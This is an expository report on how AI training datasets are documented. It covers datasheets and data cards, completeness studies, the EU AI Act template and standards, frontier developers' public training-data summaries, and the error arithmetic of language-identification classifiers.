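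A dataset's creator can avoid the question about representativeness by treating the dataset as complete in itself. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would rule this out, because they regard every dataset as a sample of some larger population. They also want creators to name that population, state the purpose of the sampling and explain what they mean by "representative".

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a form for documenting language data that focuses on the people who wrote, spoke or labelled it. Dataset creators describe why they chose the texts and which variety of a language they contain, precisely enough to distinguish Mexican Spanish from the Spanish of Spain. They also give the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class of the speakers or writers, and similar facts about the annotators. A researcher who has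 recorded two hundred interviews can supply all these details, but nobody can do so for a web crawl because its writers are mostly anonymous.

*Data Cards* (2022), by Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson of Google, proposes a format that presents similar information in layers, with short answers for readers in a hurry and the reasoning underneath. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, calls the description on each dataset's page a "dataset card". The card's language entry is a list of codes, such as "sw" for Swahili, which by itself is only a claim that the dataset covers those languages.

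Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset in a file that software can read. The file lists the dataset's name, licence, version and structure. It can also include a checksum for each data file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. An optional extension adds free-text fields for details such as known biases and the period of collection. A program can confirm that the data files match their checksums and that the field on biases contains text, but it can't check whether the text is true.

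None of these forms requires a figure for each language's share. In *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) asked the EU to include one in its public summary. They proposed "estimates of proportions of relevant categories and characteristics" wherever feasible, and an explanation of how filtering might have changed the make-up of the data. The Commission's final template includes neither.

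### A datasheet for C4

C4, the English-only corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, is a good test case because its text, its source archive and the code that produced it are public. The table gives short answers to some of the questions from datasheets and data statements, with the kind of evidence behind each answer.

| Question | Answer for C4 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How large is it? | 365 million documents, 156 billion tokens | Computation. Anyone can download and count it, though the token count depends on the software that splits the text. |
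| What is it a sample of, and how did the builders choose? | Common Crawl's April 2019 archive, filtered by fixed rules | Computation. Others can run the code on the same archive. |
| What language is it in? | English | Estimate, from a classifier's confidence score |
| Where do the pages come from? | About half from servers in the United States | Estimate, from the server addresses of a sample of pages |
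| When did people write it? | Mostly in the decade before the crawl | Estimate, from the dates when the Internet Archive first saved a sample of pages |
| Who wrote it? | Unknown | None. Guesses from names or writing style would be the only option. |
| Why did the builders make it? | To train T5, Google's language model | The builders' word |

The estimates of place and date come from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the corpus from outside. Another team could draw a new sample and get nearly the same figures. But a server in Virginia can host a blog written in Lagos, so both teams would be measuring where the text was hosted, which is slightly different from the information required on the form.

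An auditor can check the answer to the datasheet's question about representativeness only if the "larger set" is the April 2019 archive and not the whole English-language web. An auditor who compares each domain's share before and after filtering will certainly find differences, because the builders filtered the pages to change the mix.

The datasets in *Retiring Adult* (2021) come from a US Census Bureau survey, and their datasheet describes them as samples of the US population. The datasets' creators also supply scripts that regenerate them from the bureau's public files. The bureau draws its sample from a list in which each address has a known chance of selection, so Neyman's method applies to these datasets but not to C4.

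### How much of the forms people fill in

The most detailed count is in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025). It covers the 25 most popular datasets on each of four repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the University of California, Irvine's collection) and records which of 39 items of information, drawn largely from the datasheet questions, appeared on each dataset's download page. Very few of the 100 datasets had more than half of the items that applied to them. The study first appeared at a conference in 2023, and the repositories have grown a great deal since.

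Most of the gaps were in information an auditor would need to assess representativeness. Of the 100 pages, 92 described what the records were and 95 described tasks people had already used the dataset for. Only 53 explained how the creators had acquired the data, 39 how they had sampled, cleaned or labelled it, and 19 over what period they had collected it. Of the 38 datasets that concerned people, about six had pages describing whether individuals or subpopulations were identifiable. Two of the 100 pages warned against using the dataset for some purpose.

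This probably understates how much the creators had documented, since Rondina and colleagues didn't count information that appeared only in an accompanying paper. But they checked only whether an answer was present, not whether it was correct. None of their 39 items covers whether a sample is representative, so a dataset could get full marks even if its creators never answered the datasheet's question about that.

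The site's design strongly affected what was documented. All 25 Kaggle datasets had summary statistics, but none of the 25 on Hugging Face did. Every Hugging Face page had information on updates, but no page at OpenML or Irvine did. A site that added a field for the share of data in each language might therefore get many answers without any change in the law.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers far more pages than earlier work, but in less depth. It examined machine-readable inventories of the components of models on Hugging Face. Of about 98,000 models, 38,542 (39%) had inventories with any information about datasets. The figure was 65% for models that cited a paper and 35% for the others. This is a low bar, since naming a dataset does not reveal its contents.

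*AdaQE-CG* (2026), which scored both model cards and data cards, reports that the more popular ones tend to be more complete. If so, the 100 popular datasets in the earlier study were probably better documented than most. Data cards for datasets labelled by crowdworkers tended to be less complete, with a correlation of −0.38, though Bender and Friedman's questions about annotators matter most for these datasets.

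A completed form may also be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces datasets to their origins, checked the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023). On popular hosting sites, it found licence information missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time. Licences are relatively easy to check because the original publisher usually posted one. A claim about who or what a dataset represents rarely has an original to compare it with, so such claims are unlikely to be more accurate.

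*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), the group's later survey of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, shows what documentation from outside can add. The group recorded by hand the languages and countries of origin of datasets going back to 1990. They found 608 languages and 67 countries. Both totals had grown over time, but the balance among languages and among countries had hardly improved since 2013. The language codes listed on a dataset's own card would show the growth in coverage but not the lack of progress in balance.

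### Why a completed form can mislead

Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, so that the questions could change what they collected. Many forms are filled in after collection, often by somebody else. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, was meant for a dataset's users rather than its creators. Its designers dropped one question because a user could answer it only by looking at the content, and merged three others, on subpopulations, identifiable people and sensitive data, because a user was unlikely to know much about them. Outsiders documenting C4 have the same problem, because they can see from the code which pages the builders removed, but only the builders know which alternatives they tried and why they rejected them.

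Datasets also change after they are documented. Suppose a corpus has 900 tokens of English and 100 of Swahili, and its card gives Swahili's share as 10%. If the maintainers add a crawl that doubles the English and contains no Swahili, the share falls to 100/1,900, or 5.3%, but the corpus's name and card may stay the same. Rondina and colleagues found no page that explained what happens to older versions and none that listed corrections. Croissant's checksums help because a changed file no longer matches its recorded checksum, but only if the maintainers publish a new description with each release. Ojewale and colleagues similarly complain that datasheets, which people often compile by hand from internal notes, describe a dataset at a single moment.

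Labels cause a less visible problem, because a classifier's guesses can end up looking like counts. Suppose one builder runs a language classifier on Common Crawl, a second takes the pages labelled Swahili, and a third mixes them into a larger corpus and reports the Swahili share. That share depends on software the third builder may never have tested. The datasheet requires creators to state whether someone observed each fact directly or inferred it, with "model-based guesses for age or language" as an example, and whether they validated the result. But a builder can meet this requirement by truthfully answering that the labels came from a well-known classifier and that nobody checked them.

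The more basic weakness is that no one has to attach evidence to a datasheet. Another laboratory can check a capacitor against its datasheet using tests standardised by bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission. No such test exists for a dataset's representativeness, and a creator can fill in the verification section with "we inspected a sample by hand". Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

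Still, a specific answer is useful even without proof, because it can be shown to be false. If C4's form gives its source as the April 2019 archive, a single page describing an event from 2020 would refute it. Specific answers also help auditors decide where to look. Dodge and colleagues knew which archive to compare with C4 and which filters to suspect because the builders had published both. The Data Provenance Initiative could find licence errors only where a site had stated a licence. Outsiders can't check answers about a closed corpus when they are published, but a regulator or court that later obtains the data can compare it with a specific, dated statement, which it couldn't usefully do with a description like "broad and diverse".

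### The standards for Article 10

Official standards could have more effect than voluntary forms because companies have a legal reason to follow them. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists the international ISO/IEC 5259 standards on data quality for machine learning as published. Part 2 sets out a data quality model that includes representativeness as a characteristic, with measures and guidance on reporting them. Part 3 covers data quality management but, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". A company could therefore follow Part 3 and still end up with an unrepresentative dataset.

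The European standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. One of its two most relevant drafts, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, describes it as defining "metrics and methodology" for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness in any training, validation or test data. An official test of representativeness is most likely to appear in this draft, but the test isn't public. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which Europe's trade union confederation helps to produce, reported that the committee aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June, before public comment, and that work in progress was confidential. Portail Qualité still listed the draft as under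 development in July.

*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), slides by the head of the working group, gives an early outline of the standard, with chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, and maintenance until a dataset is retired. The maintenance chapter could fix the problem of versions. Davenport also asked for help with measures of bias, and said the group was leaving aside the AI Act's permission to use sensitive personal data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". A provider that needs ethnicity data to check whom its dataset represents would have to interpret that phrase itself.

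The second draft, prEN 18283, covers bias and has been open for public comment since October 2026. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, providers identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing. They must test both the data and the system's output, and they record their choices in a "bias profile". The system must be shown to be acceptable rather than presumed so.

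That burden can change the result. Suppose the Belgian firm with the nursing tool expects 12% of applicants to hold foreign diplomas and allows its data to be off by up to five percentage points, so the share must be between 7% and 17%. It checks 100 training records and finds nine with foreign diplomas. The gap between nine and twelve could easily be due to chance, so the data would pass if it were presumed acceptable. But with so few records, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. Because that range extends below 7%, the data would fail under the draft's approach. If the firm checked 1,000 records and found 90, the range would narrow to between 7.2% and 10.8%, and the data would pass.

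If a firm fixes the tolerance first, it can't choose one to fit a bad result, provided it hasn't already looked at the data. An inspector would struggle to establish that without a time-stamped log. The firm can also choose a loose tolerance, and the choice of metric gives it just as much freedom. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in one and 20 in the other. A tool that recommends 30 people from each group treats the groups equally by one measure, while a tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, 40 and 16, does so by another.

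Data-quality metrics can conflict with representativeness. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published 18 such metrics in 2026, separate from the Article 10 standards. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that ETSI's researchers tried them on an old US census dataset, in which about 31% of men and 11% of women were high earners, and that this gap counted as a warning sign of bias. If American incomes were that unequal at the time, an accurate sample would trigger the same warning, and a provider could remove it only by making the data less like the population.

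Even a strict bias standard would do little for outsiders, because the bias profile goes only to the authorities. The drafting is also hard to follow from outside, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to open it up. The first of the AI Act standards, on quality management, went out for comment in late 2025 and reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, after failing its first vote and drawing 1,288 comments. At the same pace, the bias standard would arrive in autumn 2027, weeks before Article 10 starts to apply to hiring tools, and the dataset standard later still. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on any draft that passes its public comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate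 the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee will then deal with any comments in the next version, so the first official test of representativeness may take effect with known faults.

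## What frontier developers disclose about their data

The European standards on representative data are unfinished, but developers already publish the summaries of their training data that the AI Act requires. For large closed developers, the fullest official account of the languages in the data is usually a sentence or two in these summaries.

### What the developers have published

According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026), the data has "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages" and also draws on languages spoken elsewhere. The summary reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, the highest of the template's three ranges, which has no upper limit. If Maltese made up 0.001% of the corpus, that would be 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion and a billion in a corpus of 100 trillion.

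OpenAI gives no figure for "strong" or "substantial". The sentence could mean that each of the EU's 24 official languages is substantially represented, or only that the 24 are as a group. A corpus with plenty of German, French and Spanish but almost no Maltese or Irish would fit the second reading. English text would also count, since English is one of the 24. OpenAI also writes that the corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", which would be true even if the corpus fell short of that aim.

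Some of the text in smaller languages may be machine-written. OpenAI says it uses its own and other companies' models to generate data for areas, including languages, where specialised training data is "comparatively scarce". It doesn't name the languages or say how much data it generates. As in the earlier example of English pages translated into Swahili, this could raise a language's share of the training data without adding anything its speakers wrote.

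OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify which of the archive's crawls it used. It gives the collection period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages. The document covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the same description could apply to later versions trained on newer data.

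Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, is a little more specific. It says the sources "deliberately include a diverse range of global languages", and gives English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples with many speakers and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of "comparably lower volumes". Korean has around 80 million speakers and Breton at most a couple of hundred thousand, so the second group seems to be defined by amount of data rather than number of speakers. Still, Anthropic commits to having included seven named languages. It has since published summaries for newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

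Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google is the only one of these three companies to use the word "representative". Google says its models "are trained to work with a breadth of languages", including the EU's official ones, "representative of the internet in general". This describes what the models are trained to do and gives little information about the corpus. "Representative" could refer to which languages appear or to how much text each one has, and "the internet" could mean web pages or users. By the estimates given earlier, English accounts for 40 to 50% of web pages but about 26% of internet users, so Google could defend a corpus with either share of English.

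Google probably didn't derive this sentence from measurements of one corpus. *Gemma 4*, an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, notes that Google's summary for Gemma 4 differs only minimally from the one for Gemini, a separate model. Maynard, who compared several summaries on a personal website, found that Google had answered only three of the template's six questions about kinds of source. A blank answer means that Google hasn't stated whether it used that kind of data.

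DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its model card for V4, the company writes that it relies on "high-quality, large-scale, and diverse data sources". It was more precise about the earlier V3. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company as saying that it trained V3's base version only on web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". One dataset of model-written text in the corpus would refute that claim. The report also mentions data licensed from outside suppliers, but it isn't clear whether the e-books came from them.

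### An open model for comparison

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, which is not a frontier model but has an open corpus. The institute ticks the same size range as OpenAI and Anthropic, but also gives the text's size as 17 trillion tokens and names the tokenizer. It reports more than 1,000 languages, or 1,782 language-script pairs, in which a language written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters counts twice. It also lists its main text datasets with links and licences, including FineWeb-2, the derived corpus that supplies most of the languages.

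The institute's one claim about proportions is that the amount of data in each language "reflects the natural frequency of web data". This has the same problem as Google's claim, since nobody can measure the whole web. An auditor could instead compare the shares with those in Common Crawl, but would have reason to expect differences. FineWeb-2 contains no English, so the English share depends on how much the institute added from other collections. The institute also filtered for quality and toxicity, and removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies archived years before. The removal changes the shares if publishers opt out more often in some languages than in others.

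Even this summary has gaps. The institute ticks "yes" for using crawlers and synthetic data but describes neither. When it published the summary, it had released the code that prepared the text for version 1 but not yet for version 1.5. It says that its data improves representation for communities whose languages are missing from most leading models. Outsiders can't verify this from those models' summaries, because the developers don't publish complete lists of languages.

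### Which statements could be proved false

A testable claim needs a target, a unit, a tolerance and a stage. For the EU summaries, the template fixes the stage. The table shows which of the other three parts each claim lacks, what evidence would refute it and who has that evidence.

| Statement | What it lacks | What would prove it false | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "substantial representation across EU official languages" | Target, unit, tolerance | Only a near-total absence of these languages | OpenAI |
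| OpenAI: more than 10 trillion text tokens | The software used to count tokens | A count clearly below 10 trillion | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: sources include Basque, Breton and Korean | Amounts | No text in one of the three | Anthropic |
| Google: languages "representative of the internet in general" | A measurable target, unit, tolerance | Nothing, unless Google defines "the internet" | Nobody |
| DeepSeek, on V4: "diverse data sources" | Everything | Nothing, short of a single source | DeepSeek |
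| DeepSeek, on V3: no synthetic data | A rule for model-written text found on web pages | One synthetic dataset in the corpus | DeepSeek |
| Swiss National AI Institute: 17 trillion tokens in 1,782 language-script pairs | Nothing essential | A different count | Anyone who rebuilds the corpus |
| Swiss National AI Institute: amounts reflect "natural frequency" | A measurable target, tolerance | A large mismatch with Common Crawl, if that is the target | Anyone who rebuilds the corpus |

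Closed developers' claims that could be proved false are about the size or coverage of their data, not its proportions. Anthropic's, for example, would still be true if Opus 5's training data included only one page of Breton.

The difference would matter most if a regulator or court obtained the data. It could quickly check Anthropic's corpus for Breton, but with Google's it would face a dispute over what Google had meant.

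### How completely developers fill in the template

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 metrics for grading the summaries. Gahntz, who works at Mozilla, had earlier helped write the proposal that the EU require estimated proportions. Each metric covers one part of a summary and one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the "transparency" grade, which measures how much a developer discloses and how clearly. Accessibility and comprehension make up the "usefulness" grade, which measures whether readers such as copyright holders can act on the information. The section on general information, which includes languages, has 54 metrics, and the section on crawled data has 46.

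The AI Accountability Lab scores developers' training-data summaries as percentages, with letter grades from A+ to F. Its *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary for an earlier model 67.59% for transparency, a C+, and 47.52% for usefulness, a D+. The section on public datasets scores only 7.69% for usefulness. The evaluators deducted points on several metrics because Common Crawl was the only large dataset OpenAI had named. They also faulted OpenAI for not listing the languages or giving any national, regional or demographic detail. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56.45% for transparency, a C, and 48.92% for usefulness, a D+.

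These grades don't measure whether the statements are true, because the evaluators had only the document to work from. This applies even to "correctness", on which GPT-5.5's summary scores 86.63%. The faults the evaluators recorded under that heading include badly formatted dates and a missing link to the document's authoritative source. A developer that invented a neat table of language shares would probably get a better grade than OpenAI did. The framework also treats representativeness as a minor matter, because its main purpose is to help people exercise legal rights over their data.

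The number of summaries has grown quickly. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models under the new rules without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries from any provider by 12 January 2026, but the AI Accountability Lab's grades page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December.

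The lab had graded 64 of those 80 summaries. All 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro summary received a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, and DeepSeek's V4 summary received a D+ for both. The Apertus 1.5 summary received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The seven summaries with an A+ for usefulness came from Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss institute, which publish open language models, and from Bria, which makes image generators. None of the four is a frontier developer.

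The lab also counted 46 models that needed a summary but for which it could find none. It calls this analysis preliminary, and the total depends on which models need their own summary. For example, the lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, but Google names that model as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family and so treats the family's summary as covering it. The lab objects to family-wide summaries because a developer can train models in the same family differently. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in the same family. The lab accepts that one summary might legally cover both if Luna is the base for Sol, but it plans to treat such models as separate.

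On 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a more serious gap: no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires domain names. OpenAI's September summary doesn't name them either. Under "most relevant domain names", it lists categories such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". Anthropic mentions technical documentation and maths sites, and says the domains include .com, .org and .net "alongside sites from a range of different countries".

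A list of domains would have been the best public evidence of where the text came from. An outsider could have used it to check for Polish newspapers or Kenyan forums. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary doesn't show whether Reddit was among the sources.

The lab also found that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version. An auditor therefore can't tell which of more than a decade of crawls a provider used, whereas C4's auditors knew which single crawl it came from.

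### Language shares in open models

Frontier developers might be expected to disclose little about their data, since they sell access to closed models, but many models released for download also come with little disclosure. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 such releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases, for which the developer published the model but little of what went into it, met 5.2 indicators on average. The 14 open-source releases, which included training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it, met an average of 16.1.

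To meet the indicator for language composition, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the documents, give its share to two significant figures, and explain how it labelled the languages. Only two of the 41 releases met it, both from 2023: Meta's Llama 2 and the first group of Falcon models, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Three releases met the indicator for domain composition, which requires developers to give the shares of categories such as news, code and social media. They were OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and two versions of K2, an open-source model from the LLM360 project. Thirty-seven releases met the indicator for data size.

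None of the 14 open-source releases met the language indicator, not even the original Apertus. Anyone can download their data, but the developers haven't stated each language's share. For closed models, neither the data nor the shares are available. An auditor can calculate the shares from released data, but has to choose which unit to count and which labelling software to use, and another auditor might choose differently. Islam and Zaman likewise distinguish between deriving an answer from released files and receiving "an explicit, release-specific account".

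The indicator is a limited test of representativeness. It counts documents, and counting tokens instead can rank languages differently. The 1% threshold also excludes most of the world's languages. In a corpus the size of Apertus 1.5's, a language could make up 0.9% of the data, about 150 billion tokens, without having to be listed.

The indicator can also miss useful information. Llama 3.1 failed it because Meta described software that identifies 176 languages but didn't give each language's share of the data. Meta did report the overall training mix, which was 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The multilingual figure could be proved false, unlike any closed developer's statement about language shares. Meta had disclosed more about sources for Llama 1, giving sampling proportions for seven of them, from 67% for Common Crawl to 2% for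 the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These proportions described what the model trained on, not just what Meta had collected.

Later releases often disclosed less. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within a family, and the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Some losses did not show in the totals. Llama 3.1 scored 8, up from Llama 2's 6, because Meta had explained its data processing better, but it lost the point for language composition.

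A company could lose points without having decided to hide anything. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation towards a release only if the developer explicitly stated that it still applied, so a company that kept the same data and didn't mention it would lose points. They chose the 41 releases themselves and required a technical report for nearly all of them, which probably favoured well-documented models. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and both authors then verified every score. The second author worked from the first's records, so they couldn't calculate how often two independent scorers would agree.

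### Scores for the closed developers

The 24 indicators come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, based on their flagship models of spring 2025, including closed ones. Five of the 100 concern the properties of the data: its size, languages and domains, whether an independent organisation has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. Companies met 15% of these five on average, the lowest result for any topic. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and xAI met none.

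IBM met all five indicators for its Granite 3.3 model, so at least one large company was willing to publish its language shares. The software company Writer met two, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta met only the size indicator, so Writer is the only other company that could have met the language indicator. IBM has been less thorough in Europe, where the AI Accountability Lab counts four of its newer Granite models among those without a public summary.

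The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, since 55 indicators were new and Wan and colleagues had made several others stricter. But some companies also withdrew from the process. Seven submitted their own reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before, and the index's team compiled reports for the other six from public documents.

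The EU summaries have improved only slightly on those results. The index requires developers to disclose the size of their data to one significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens. The Swiss institute's figure of 17 trillion would meet this requirement. "More than 10 trillion" would not, although it gives more information than OpenAI had disclosed for its 2025 model.

### Reasons for brevity

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't explain in their summaries why they disclose so little. xAI gave the clearest argument from a developer in its lawsuit against California's disclosure law, saying that details of training data are trade secrets. The Commission accepted much the same argument when it designed the template. A developer can fairly reply to its critics that no field in the template requires a language's share of the data, and that the lab's evaluators marked OpenAI down for describing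 its languages in words, which the template allows.

This defence works only for fields that the template leaves vague, so it doesn't excuse the missing domain names. The AI Accountability Lab cites that omission in accusing most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The European Commission also calls the template a "common minimal baseline", so developers can add more, as the Swiss institute did with its token count.

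Among the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 index, one told Wan and colleagues that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and another that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The last reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

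Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits give developers a strong incentive not to disclose their data, and they cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one with authors. A list of crawled domains could help a publisher decide whether to sue, so legal risk may well explain why nobody has provided one. Legal risk does much less to explain why developers don't disclose the mix of languages, because a publisher couldn't prove that a developer had copied its articles by learning that 2.1% of the corpus was Arabic.

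A precise figure carries a different legal risk because it can turn out to be wrong. A developer that reports its training data is 2.1% Arabic could face a regulator, customer or journalist with evidence that the true share was 1.2%, while one that reports "substantial representation" could not. Vague wording is therefore legally safer even when a company has nothing to hide, and companies are unlikely to stop preferring it while it carries no penalty.

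Wan and colleagues' main reply is that these pressures apply to the whole industry, yet companies' scores for data range from zero to 100%. They conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's choices. IBM's example supports this conclusion, but less strongly for frontier models, because IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and so had a much smaller investment to protect than OpenAI or Google would. Meta's record is better evidence, because the company published language shares for Llama 2's training data while competing directly with OpenAI and Google.

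The AI Accountability Lab expects the Commission to revise the template over time and has sent its recommendations to the AI Office. The Foundation Model Transparency Index already has suitable wording for a field on languages. This field would require each developer to publish the share of every language that makes up more than 1% of its data and to name the software that assigned the language labels. The shares would be specific enough to test, but only as accurate as that software.

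## How language identification works and where it fails

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so a developer that reports the languages in its corpus relies on software that labels each piece of text. Counts of the languages on the web come from the same kind of software, so *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020), a Google study, advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt". The error is probably small for English, because the labels are very accurate for large languages and clean text. But most pages labeled as a small language may be in another language or contain no language at all.

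### From characters to a label

Many classifiers used on large corpora follow a design called fastText. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical one, which labels text in more than 1,600 languages. The program cuts the text into overlapping runs of two to five characters, so that "the" gives "th", "he" and "the". Each run has a list of 256 numbers, which the program learned from sentences whose language was already known. The program averages the lists for all the runs in the text and uses the average to calculate a score for every language. It then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

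Suppose a sentence gets raw scores of 4 for Danish, 2 for Norwegian and 1 for Swedish. Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the corpus builder sets a threshold of 0.5, the program labels the sentence "Danish". With a threshold of 0.9, the program marks it "undetermined", and the builder usually discards it.

Raising the threshold removes some wrong labels but also some correct ones. Recall is the share of a language's text that gets the right label, and precision is the share of text given a label that is actually in that language. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of text in other languages that wrongly gets the label. On a test set of translated sentences in 196 languages, raising GlotLID's threshold from 0 to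 0.5 cut the average false-positive rate from 0.42% to 0.13%. It also lowered F1 from 0.917 to 0.887 because more correctly labeled text fell below the threshold.

Builders also choose whether to label whole documents or single lines. FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0, two very large multilingual corpora, have one label per document, while the builders of OSCAR, an older corpus drawn from Common Crawl, labelled each line. If a document that is 60% Welsh and 40% English is labelled Welsh, all its tokens count towards the Welsh total.

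A classifier can only assign labels from its own list, so the number of languages a developer can report depends partly on which classifier it uses. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that the classifier for mC4, Google's multilingual counterpart to C4, covers 107 languages, while those for CulturaX and HPLT's second release cover 176 and 193. GlotLID, which labelled FineWeb2 itself, covers 1,880. Apertus 1.5's figure of more than 1,000 languages depends largely on GlotLID, because FineWeb2 supplied most of those languages.

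Text in a language the program has no label for often gets the label of a similar language, an error that Caswell and colleagues call an "out-of-model cousin". Text in an unfamiliar script can also get a high score for an unrelated language. This happens because fastText saves memory by assigning every run of characters to one of a fixed number of slots, a million in GlotLID, even if the run never occurred in the training data. Runs from an unfamiliar script therefore share slots with familiar ones. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, reduced this problem in a later version of GlotLID by adding 157 "undetermined" labels, each trained on random characters from a script for which they had no reliable text. They also added labels for garbled PDFs and other junk text from the web.

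### Why rare languages get mostly wrong pages

Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in one small language. A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% for that language would label 9,500 of those pages correctly. It would also give the label to about 100,000 pages in other languages, so its precision would be 9,500/109,500, or about 9%. A developer that counted labels would report about eleven times as many pages in the language as the crawl contains.

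The same classifier would look excellent on a typical test. Given 10,000 pages in the language and 10,000 in others, it would identify 9,500 of the pages in the language and make about one false positive, for a precision of 99.99%. Caswell and colleagues therefore warn that precision and F1 from such balanced tests are misleading, and recommend reporting recall and the false-positive rate instead.

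Kargaran and colleagues showed the effect with real text. They measured a corpus's "cleanness", or precision, which is the share of the text under a label that belongs there. When every language had about the same number of test sentences, GlotLID's label for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, had a cleanness of 0.91, with 103 false positives. They then copied the Tibetan sentences 100 times to imitate a web on which Tibetan was far more common. The false positives from Tibetan rose to 10,300, and cleanness fell to 0.09, although the classifier hadn't changed. The same arithmetic raises cleanness for large languages. In another of their test sets, Spanish had a cleanness of 0.34 when all languages were about equal in size and at least 0.99 when Spanish was 100 times larger.

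An auditor who knows the recall and the false-positive rate can work backwards from the count of labels. The observed share is the true share times the recall, plus everything else times the false-positive rate. Rearranging gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

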